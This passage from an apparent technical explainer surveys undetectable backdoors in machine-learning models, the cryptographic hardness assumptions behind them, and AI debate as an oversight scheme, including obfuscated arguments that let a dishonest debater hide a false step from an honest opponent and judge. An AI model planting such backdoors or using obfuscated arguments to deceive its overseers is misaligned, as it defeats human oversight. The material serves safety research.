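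The result assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, and getting them can be the hardest part. If an attacker poisons a model to respond to one long random password, a defender who has seen the password knows the rule, but the theorem offers no way to find the password. In the experiment with several strings, Kaneko also tried a defender who had no labelled examples and used a program called Piccolo to search the model for likely triggers. For rules with one or two strings, that defender did as well as one with correct labels. For rules with three to eight, it needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

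### Why these results do not contradict the undetectability theorems

Dynamic defences can work against the cosine backdoor without contradicting the theorem that it is undetectable. The theorem is about a client who must judge the model itself before any trigger appears, while a dynamic defence is applied to each input as it arrives. As ARC notes, the 2022 paper that introduced the backdoor also describes a dynamic defence, which averages the model's answers over random changes to the input and works if the clean model is smooth enough.

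Kaneko's result covers only rules that reach the model through labels. It doesn't cover the cosine backdoor, which enters through the random numbers used in training, or the signature-based one, which requires changing the model directly. It also doesn't cover the method Draguns and colleagues used in 2024, when they wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Nor does it apply to an attacker who uses a secret key to choose the training inputs and labels them normally.

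A client can make a backdoor useless to the trainer without learning whether the trainer planted one, because the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. No efficient comparison of the original model's answers with the cleaned ones can reliably expose the backdoor, since such a comparison would be a detector of the kind that the theorems rule out.

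## How well supported the hardness assumptions are

Most of the hidden flaws described so far stay hidden only if some unproved hardness assumption is true. Some of these assumptions imply others, and the evidence for them varies widely.

### Which assumption implies which

P ≠ NP is the weakest of these assumptions, requiring only that some NP problem be hard in the worst case. Average-case hardness also requires that someone can efficiently generate hard inputs, and one-way functions require that they can generate the solutions along with the inputs. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies average-case hardness, or whether average-case hardness implies one-way functions.

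The planted clique conjecture implies that one-way functions exist, and so does the assumed hardness of *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem Regev introduced in 2005. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of numbers and publishes many linear equations in them, modulo some fixed number, with a small error added to each right-hand side. If the secret is x = 3 and y = 5 and the modulus is 17, then 4x + 7y is 47, which leaves 13 when divided by 17, and the published value might be 14. Gaussian elimination would quickly recover the secret from exact equations, but it adds multiples of equations together, which makes the errors grow until they swamp the values. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the published values from random numbers. Regev proved that such an algorithm would give an efficient quantum method for approximating the shortest steps in every lattice. Unlike planted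 clique, LWE is known to give public-key encryption.

iO doesn't fit into this order, since it would exist even if P equalled NP. Komargodski and colleagues proved in 2014, however, that iO yields one-way functions if NP-complete problems are hard in a slightly stronger sense than P ≠ NP requires. The candidate function takes random bits and uses them to obfuscate a circuit that always outputs 0. Suppose someone could invert it. To find out whether another circuit of the same size ever outputs 1, they could obfuscate that circuit and look for random bits that produce the same code from the always-0 circuit. If the other circuit never outputs 1, the two obfuscations look alike, so the inverter works as usual. If it does output 1 somewhere, no such bits exist, because obfuscation preserves behaviour. The inverter would therefore solve an NP-complete problem.

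### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for cryptography based on hard problems. Aaronson points to five possible worlds, described by Impagliazzo in 1995, that differ in what someone planting a flaw could do.

| World | What is true there | What a planter can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Hide nothing for long, if the flaw is easy to check |
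| Heuristica | Hard inputs exist, but nobody can generate them efficiently | Spend about as long looking for a good hiding place as an inspector spends searching it |
| Pessiland | Hard inputs are easy to generate, but not together with their answers | Publish programs whose flaws are hard to find, without knowing where the flaws are |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Plant a flaw and keep its location secret |
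| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Do the same, with more tools for hiding the flaw |

A proof of P ≠ NP would exclude Algorithmica, at least in its strict form, but we might still live in Heuristica or Pessiland. Neither world has one-way functions, and without them nobody could quickly plant a flaw, know where it is and expect it to stay hidden from people who read the code.

### What each result depends on

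If an assumption failed, the proofs that use it would fail too, although a particular flaw might stay hidden for some other reason.

| Earlier result | Assumption whose failure would bring it down |
|---|---|
| A payment trigger behind a stored hash | SHA-256 is hard to invert |
| Hidden cliques well below √n, and the backdoor in ReLU networks | Planted clique |
| Undetectable tampering with bundled assets | Planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect |
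| Encryption from a hidden clique | A stronger form of planted clique, or the hardness of noisy equations with few unknowns each |
| A bad input that the checker can't recognise, and circuits that no efficient defender can protect | iO or one-way functions |
| The signature-based backdoor for any model | One-way functions |
| The cosine backdoor | Lattice problems are hard for quantum computers |
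| Collisions that only the trainer knows | For the trainer's advantage, lattice problems are hard; for undetectability, none |

If no one-way functions existed, every assumption in the table except the first and the existence of iO would be false. SHA-256 is a single function of fixed size, so a theorem about how difficulty grows with input size wouldn't settle how hard it is to invert. But the existence of one-way functions is the safest assumption here, because it is false only if every candidate fails. Levin constructed a specific function that is one-way if any function is. The defences that work by voting, by measuring depth in decision trees or by averaging along random lines need no hardness assumption.

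### Predicting hardness from simple polynomials

Lattice problems have a proof linking typical cases to the worst case. Most planted problems in statistics have nothing as strong, and theorists often rely on the low-degree method instead. It asks whether any simple polynomial in the data can tell planted objects from untouched ones. In a graph, the number of links is a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles, as Wein notes, is one of degree 3. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, define the low-degree *advantage* as the largest value that any polynomial up to a given degree can achieve for

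(average on planted objects − average on untouched objects) / (standard deviation on untouched objects).

For planted cliques, a short calculation shows where the √n threshold comes from. One test, as in Kunisky and Mao's algorithm, is to add up the scores of a small pattern over the whole graph. For a pattern with v nodes, the total's advantage is about (k/√n)ᵛ divided by the square root of the number of ways to map the pattern onto itself. With a clique of k = 100 in a graph of n = 1,000,000 nodes, k/√n is 0.1. The advantage is then 0.007 for single links and 0.0004 for triangles, so bigger patterns do worse. With a clique of 10,000, k/√n is 10, and the advantage rises from about 71 for links to about 408 for triangles. Wein explains that all low-degree polynomials, which can combine many patterns, provably fail when k is well below √n.

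Theorists usually treat failure at degrees slightly above log n as evidence that polynomial-time algorithms fail too. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the method has correctly predicted the thresholds for planted clique, community detection, group testing and many other problems. These predictions are judged correct because they match the best known algorithms, so better algorithms that everyone has missed could still exist.

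### How the general conjecture failed

Hopkins turned the method into a general conjecture in 2018. It applied when untouched graphs consist of independent coin flips and relabelling the nodes doesn't change how likely a planted graph is. It also required noise, with each link having some fixed probability of being replaced by a fresh coin flip. The noise excludes known exceptions such as exact linear equations, because Gaussian elimination breaks down when a few of them are wrong. No polynomial-time test was then supposed to be reliable if polynomials of degree (log n)^(1+c) had only bounded advantage for some c > 0. In a stronger version, failure up to degree D was supposed to mean that a reliable test needed a running time of roughly n^D.

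In May 2025, Buhai and colleagues disproved the stronger version. They used an error-correcting code to hide the values of a random polynomial in a graph. Tests of degree up to nearly n have zero advantage, so under the stronger version, detection should take close to exponential time. But an inspector can guess which roughly log n rows of the graph hold the encoded values, then run a standard decoder. Trying every guess takes only n^O(log n) steps.

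*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the remaining, polynomial-time version. Its counterexample is a graph in which each node gets a hidden list of bits, and a random rule applied to two nodes' lists decides whether they are linked. The lists are chosen so that no small group of them satisfies a linear relation. As a result, any set of up to about (log n)² links is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, and variants extend this to any higher fixed power of log n. Low-degree polynomials therefore have exactly zero advantage in distinguishing this graph from one whose links are independent coin flips.

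The lists have a weakness, though, because they are the values of simple polynomials in only about log n hidden bits. For each of √n nodes, the test records the links to a small set of reference nodes. It multiplies these entries in many combinations, which gives one long column of bits per node. The columns are linearly dependent in a planted graph but almost certainly independent in an untouched one. Gaussian elimination reveals the dependence even after a small fixed share of the links has become random. The test takes about n² steps, roughly the time needed to read the graph.

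Neither counterexample gives a faster algorithm for planted cliques. Both rely on algebraic structure that the researchers built in, and nobody has identified similar structure in a clique. The theorems about polynomials and the bounds on sum-of-squares and statistical-query algorithms also still hold. But a low-degree calculation is no longer enough to support a hardness assumption, even when all of Hopkins's conditions hold. Theorists also need a reason to think the problem has no hidden algebraic structure, and Mao says that finding a natural condition to exclude such structure is an open problem. Hidden structure is a bigger concern for newly designed problems, such as those behind experimental encryption schemes, than for planted clique, which people have attacked in many other ways.

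Chen and Li proved that the method's predictions are reliable in a more limited setting, where a pattern is planted in a sparse random graph whose average number of links per node stays constant as the graph grows. If low-degree polynomials fail to detect the pattern and it is sufficiently tree-like, then once noise is added, no test can detect it, however long it runs. A theorem of this form can't explain why cliques smaller than √n are hard to find, because exhaustive search detects them.

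### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted an older and better-known conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under the ETH, solving 3-SAT formulas with n variables takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent below any fixed fraction of n for large enough n. The algorithm also counts the solutions. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October without human input, and the result has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

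The new bound still allows running times that are far from polynomial, such as 2^(n/log n), so the result is consistent with P ≠ NP and the existence of one-way functions. It does rule out some extreme assumptions. For example, inverting a function can't require 2^(δn) steps if a circuit can compute the function with a number of gates proportional to the input length. None of the results in the table needs an assumption that strong.

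The algorithm is also useless at realistic sizes. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. A formula for finding the payment trigger would have on the order of 100,000 variables, or about 2^17. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

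The refutation is still a warning about hardness assumptions in general. Researchers had believed ETH for more than two decades, largely because nobody could find a faster algorithm, and the case for planted clique and most cryptographic assumptions includes the same kind of evidence.

### Will someone prove that P ≠ NP?

Aaronson's expectation that a proof is near follows a run of AI results showing that certain problems require at least a given amount of computation. Theorists have always found such statements the hardest to prove. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the result concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant except that no terms are subtracted. Polynomial-size circuits of additions and multiplications can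 compute the determinant. Anthropic proved that such circuits for the permanent must have size at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)), which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ size of the best known circuits. A day later, OpenAI proved that the exponent for multiplying n-by-n matrices is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving that it exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

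Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but doesn't expect a proof "in my lifetime by man or machine". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he argues that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, when researchers can't even explain why neural networks work as well as they do. A reader replied that proving the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that didn't exist when Kepler posed it.

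Some techniques certainly can't settle whether P equals NP. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions the best-known barrier, which involves giving every algorithm access to an "oracle" that answers some fixed type of question in a single step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so an argument that would work equally well with any oracle can't settle the question.

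Settling whether P equals NP might change little in practice, whatever the answer. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or differ from NP while ordinary solvers handle the problems people care about. With only such a slow algorithm, flaws would stay hidden even in Algorithmica, the world where P equals NP.

### Lattice results and unpublished breakthroughs

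On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE whose equations follow a regular pattern to make encryption more efficient. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, like exhaustive search for a planted clique.

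The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the new attack currently needs vastly more computation to break NIST's lattice standards than older attacks, which were already far from feasible. Several of the group's members saw the results in advance. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, where the equations follow no pattern. The group considers the findings meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices are secure. The proof for the cosine backdoor assumes only that unstructured lattice problems are hard, and the iO construction of Jain and colleagues uses ordinary LWE, so the attack affects neither.

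Other reports concern work that nobody outside the laboratories can examine. On 25 November, Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories had unpublished cryptographic breakthroughs, but much less sure what they were. Two days later he wrote that he had specific information about a coming theoretical result that would not endanger any system in use. That description fits the lattice papers. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December as a separate matter. It reports no public record by that date of a practical break of any encryption in use.

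Without details, outsiders can't tell which assumptions those weaknesses affect. A break of elliptic-curve cryptography could falsify one of the four assumptions behind the iO construction of Jain and colleagues. The signature-based backdoor would still work, because whoever plants it could build the signatures from any remaining one-way function.

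## Arguments whose false step neither debater can find

A flaw can be as hard to find in a long argument as in a program or a model. This is a problem for *debate*, an oversight scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge, usually a person, decides who wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves, by rewarding each system for winning. The scheme depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

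### One path through a large argument

"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a person asks two systems where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument, without discussing beaches or weather, until it reaches a statement the judge can assess. If both systems argue as well as possible, that line is evidence about all the others, because each system could have steered towards its opponent's weakest point.

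A long calculation can be cut down in the same way. Suppose Alice, the first debater, claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie below 50 and how many above, and she answers 15 and 11. Bob, the second debater, knows that the upper half has only 10, so he challenges that half and Alice has to split it again. After about seven rounds, Alice is left claiming that some particular number, perhaps 91, is prime. The judge only has to add a few numbers and check whether that last number is prime.

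PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and coNP. Irving and colleagues proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a debate with a polynomial number of steps and a polynomial-time judge in which perfect play gives the right answer. A judge who hears from a single system can settle only questions in NP. In principle, then, a debate could certify that a program has no trigger, even if no short proof of this exists. Alice would claim there is none, and Bob could win only by producing one.

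### Where the theorem uses unlimited power

Perfect play requires the honest debater to find the false branch every time. With 100 numbers this is easy, because Bob can count the primes in each half. For all numbers of up to 400 bits, the debate still takes only about 400 rounds, but the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs around 2²⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁶⁰) steps. Bob would need about that many just to choose a half in the first round.

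Irving and colleagues assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power and presented the theorem as an analogy. They did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. Beth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's later debate experiments, told Filan (2021) that unlimited computing power was a "totally unreasonable assumption".

Without it, Alice can falsely claim that the payment program has no trigger and win, because Bob would have to invert SHA-256 to prove her wrong, and he can't.

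### Trials with human debaters

In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), describe the set-up. Two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who knew less physics. One defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading. Many questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.)

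The first debates were free-form and didn't work reliably, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and exploited vague wording. One argued that when the air escapes, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water but doesn't make it spill over, or the ice and air together, which don't displace more.

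The team changed the rules to deal with this. Each round focused on one disputed claim. A debater could also cross-examine a copy of the opponent saved from earlier in the debate. The copy wouldn't know which answer had since become convenient. People can't be copied, so the human trials used approximations, such as putting the question to a team-mate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Under another rule, a debater lost a few points for choosing which claim to pursue. An honest debater would win the points back on reaching the flaw, while a dishonest one attacking a sound argument would keep losing points.

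That last rule helps only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Such arguments are now called *obfuscated arguments*. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, including the ice problem and others about a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the error in their examples except to examine every step.

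To build such an argument, the debater picks a related subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, and defends both points in the same way. Barnes and Christiano also give a version in pure logic. Let F be the false conclusion and A some statement that neither debater can settle. Alice makes two claims:

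1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

The claims "A" and "if A, then F" together imply F. Since F is false, at least one of them must be false. If A is true, the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second holds trivially. Alice can split each claim again using a new statement that neither side can settle. After 20 levels she has about a million claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which.

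The logic is certain, but the evidence from the human trials is weaker. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can construct such arguments. The team had written some, looked them over and concluded that someone with practice could become good at writing them, but had not systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the errors.

### A composite number with no factors anywhere

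Factoring gives the clearest example. A computer can use the Miller–Rabin test to show that 795,360,821,677 is composite without finding a factor. The test builds on the older fact that if N is an odd prime, dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5.

Alice nevertheless claims that the large number is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor between 2 and a million, so she divides the numbers up to a million into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor other than 1. She divides whichever interval Bob challenges into ten more and makes the same claim about those. After six levels, each interval is a single number, and the judge can check the one Bob challenges by division.

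Only one of the million final claims is false, the one about 611,953. To reach it, Bob has to challenge the interval from 600,001 to 700,000, then the one from 610,001 to 620,000, and so on. If he chooses at random, he has a one-in-ten chance at each level and a one-in-a-million chance overall. Otherwise, the judge checks a true claim and Alice wins.

A computer could help Bob here by trying all million candidates. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice would now need more than 300 levels, and random challenges would succeed about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates. Known factoring methods do much better than guessing, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess. Choosing the right interval every time would still amount to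 factoring the number, and RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible. Alice planted a false step with almost no work, just by denying that any interval contains a factor, and she can't locate it either.

The Miller–Rabin test detects that a factor exists, but Bob can't use it to locate one. The bit-by-bit search for a payment trigger needed a detector that could also be used for narrower questions, and Miller–Rabin can't determine whether a number has a factor in a given interval.

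Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate in practice. Bob could present the primality test along with a proof that it works. Alice could reply that his proof must contain a mistake, but Bob might persuade the judge that a mistake in such a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They worry more about the physics arguments, because the honest and dishonest sides look much more alike in those.

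### Why the judge cannot simply reject such arguments

If the judge rejects every long argument that the opponent says contains a false step, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long, sound argument by claiming that it has one. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has located a false step, a dishonest Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it can probably be trusted, and another who says it contains an error but can't find it.

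Spot checks hardly help. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, checking a thousand at random gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, and an even chance requires checking half a million. Barnes and Christiano point out that with that much effort available, the debaters could write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate human judges read every step.

Length doesn't distinguish the two kinds of argument either. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees of two honest physics arguments, and each tree had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument expanded. For the honest side to win, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even if each step is 99% likely to be correct, an argument that depends on 60 independent steps is only about 55%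 likely to be sound.

They also considered detecting dishonest arguments by checking whether they differ from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but honest arguments often differ from it too. An expert may trust a shortcut after seeing it work on hundreds of problems, but can't demonstrate this to a layperson and so has to argue some other way. Similarly, a physicist criticizing an opponent's argument may sense that the approach is suspiciously messy but have no way to convince the judge.

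Some long arguments can still be checked safely. If an argument fails only when at least 1% of its steps are false, a few hundred random checks will almost certainly find a false step in one that fails, as they did for the sabotaged program. Later debate rules, including prover-estimator debate, also favour arguments that survive small errors. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

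They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, debate can be trusted only for questions in the class MA, where a "yes" answer has a short proof that an efficient randomized checker can verify. MA is much closer to NP than to PSPACE. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls obfuscated arguments the primary failure mode for its claim that a debate reaches the same result as the full argument would.

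### Writing the whole argument out

The first repair gave up splitting claims into subclaims. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, introduced a protocol that they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024. It has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
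3. The judge checks only that step, and Alice wins if it is correct.

Bob can now always find an error, because he can carry out the same procedure himself and compare the results line by line. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater needs time of order T log T, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For RSA-2048, the procedure could be the primality test, which takes a few thousand multiplications. If Alice falsifies one of them to make the number look prime, Bob repeats the calculation and finds the false step. She can't switch to her argument about intervals, because she would have to write out some 10³⁰⁸ claims.

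Some steps need human judgement. The theorem represents this judgement as a *human-judgement oracle*, a black box that answers small questions. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, and the judge consults it at most once, however long the argument is.

A second theorem covers judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose the debaters are reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and their instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice estimates that 75% of people would see such a flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The sample size doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K, a number that limits how much small changes in individual judgements can shift the conclusion. Even for K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20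 million answers, though a tighter analysis would presumably lower that number. Both theorems also assume that the debaters predict human judgement very accurately. How to handle questions that the judges themselves get wrong is still an open problem.

The main drawback is that somebody has to write the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to some software. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Under the 2018 rules, it would only have to explain the parts that the other system challenged.

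An AI system can answer some questions quickly even though the full argument for the answer may be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. Justifying the shortcut to a person might require an argument about as long as that data.

Bringing back subclaims can shorten the argument. Suppose an AI system reasons in 1,000 steps, each of which takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes only her own 1,000 steps and Bob picks one for her to explain, she writes 2,000 in total. But if neither of them can tell which of the first 1,000 is false, Bob may need her to expand all of them, which takes the full million steps.

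The post also suggests that Bob could respond by planting a problem of his own. In the factoring debate, he could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. Bob knows the answer, so if the copy gets it wrong, he can expose the error. This would show that Alice has been making claims about a type of question she can't answer.

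It works only if Bob can create questions, with their answers, that Alice can't tell from the real ones. For a hash function, he can choose a random input and publish its digest, as the programmer did with the payment trigger. But if the question is whether some input produces one fixed digest, he has no feasible way to plant an answer. A reader of the post also objected that the copy could say "I don't know". To use that answer against Alice, Bob would need the claim that the two questions are equally hard, and the reply conceded that nobody yet knew how to formalise it.

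### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines a problem's *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer. It proves that the problems for which a number of bits proportional to log n is enough, where n is the length of the input, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial space if it also gets a fixed set of notes, of polynomial length, for each input length. So whenever an efficient judge can settle a question by reading a whole debate, another debate lets the judge settle it by reading only a logarithmic number of bits.

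The proof represents the judge's procedure for deciding who won as a circuit. After the ordinary debate, Alice evaluates this circuit in the judge's place and writes down the output of every gate. If she reports the wrong verdict, at least one gate's output doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob names that gate. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. In a circuit with a million gates, the name takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. With a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits.

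Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs to read around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. No protocol could do much better if the answer depends on every bit of the input, because the judge must then read at least log₂ n bits for an n-bit input, which is also about 20 here.

None of this makes the false step easier for Bob to find. He can easily check the gates, because Alice has written them all out. But the gates only check who won the ordinary debate, and Bob still has to win that first. In the debate about intervals, his choices together give the smaller factor of RSA-2048, which is about 1,024 bits long. The judge could confirm that factor with a single division, but Bob would have to factor RSA-2048 to find it.

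The theorem avoids this problem by assuming, as the 2018 theorem did, that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether judges can still read so little when the debaters' computing power is limited.

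## Debate rules that penalise fragile arguments

Under the 2018 rules, Bob loses the debate about RSA-2048 because he has to choose the interval that contains a factor, and he can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to spare him that choice. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither can locate the false step, she can't do that and gains almost nothing from her obfuscated argument. But the new rules also make it hard to defend a sound argument that would fail if any one of its steps were wrong.

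### How the debaters score points

Alice starts by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer. The debate then goes through several rounds:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
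2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They can depend on each other, so he can express a belief such as "exactly one of these is false".
3. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and an agreed rule turns the results into a verdict on the claim. Alice gains points if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
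4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the random verdict. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the material the judge reads, so that Alice can't tailor her evidence to the debate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.7 points if the verdict is "true" and loses 0.3 if it is "false". If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims also imply 30%, she breaks even on average. If they imply 90%, she gains 0.6 points on average. After the opening reward, Alice gains points on average only where Bob contradicts himself or the judge and she can predict the direction of his mistake.

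### One false subclaim among a hundred

In the simplest obfuscated argument, one of q subclaims is false and neither debater has any idea which. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/q chance of being false, which is 1% if q is 100. This is consistent with his opening answer that Alice's conclusion is false.

Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 99% is too low or too high. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 points in the other, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even if she says it is too high. Splitting the subclaim into another hundred doesn't help her, because Bob spreads his remaining 1% of doubt over the new subclaims. With q subclaims per split, his probabilities are then typically off by only 1/q², or one in 10,000 here. Under the 2018 rules, Bob would have had to pick the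 false subclaim himself, and Alice would have won 99% of the time.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe a software version of this in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. A programmer submits a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but they are hard to locate, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either. Without finding a bug, Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that the parts work, and Alice can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

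### Why a sound argument can lose too

A dishonest Bob can use the same forecast against an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false, because exactly one subclaim is false and he can't tell which. His answers are consistent with each other. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can point to only a 1% error in his probability for each subclaim.

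To make up for this, the rules increase the rewards from one round to the next by a factor ρ, an upper limit on how much errors can grow between the subclaims and the conclusion. A step in an argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion's probability is within ρε of the truth whenever every subclaim's probability is within ε of the truth. In Bob's forecast, errors of 1% produced an error of 100%, so ρ has to be at least 100. With rewards 100 times larger in the next round, Alice earns as much from a 1% error there as from a 100% error in the round before.

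The factor ρ is at least 1 if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all. Bob can assign probability ε to a set of mistakes that overturns the conclusion, and probability 1 − ε to the truth. Each subclaim is then off by at most ε, and the conclusion is off by ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm has to read. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if flipping the truth values of all of them changes the conclusion. Each sensitive set gets a weight, and the sets containing any one subclaim can have a total weight of at most 1. The largest total weight possible under this limit is ρ. If a conclusion needs all q subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive set on its own and can have a weight of 1, so ρ is q. If a conclusion needs only a majority of 99 subclaims and all 99 are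 true, it takes 50 changes to overturn it, so ρ is 99/50, or about 2.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, measured Bob's errors with conditional probabilities, which was a mistake. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities instead. The marginal probability of a subclaim is its overall chance of being true, while its conditional probability is its chance of being true given how the earlier subclaims came out in the random draw.

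A subclaim's marginal and conditional probabilities can differ greatly. When Bob says that exactly one of 100 subclaims is false, the last one has a 99% marginal probability of being true. But if the first 99 all come out true in the draw, its conditional probability is zero. Alice could then object that zero is too low and be right 99% of the time, even though Bob's forecast was as good as anyone's.

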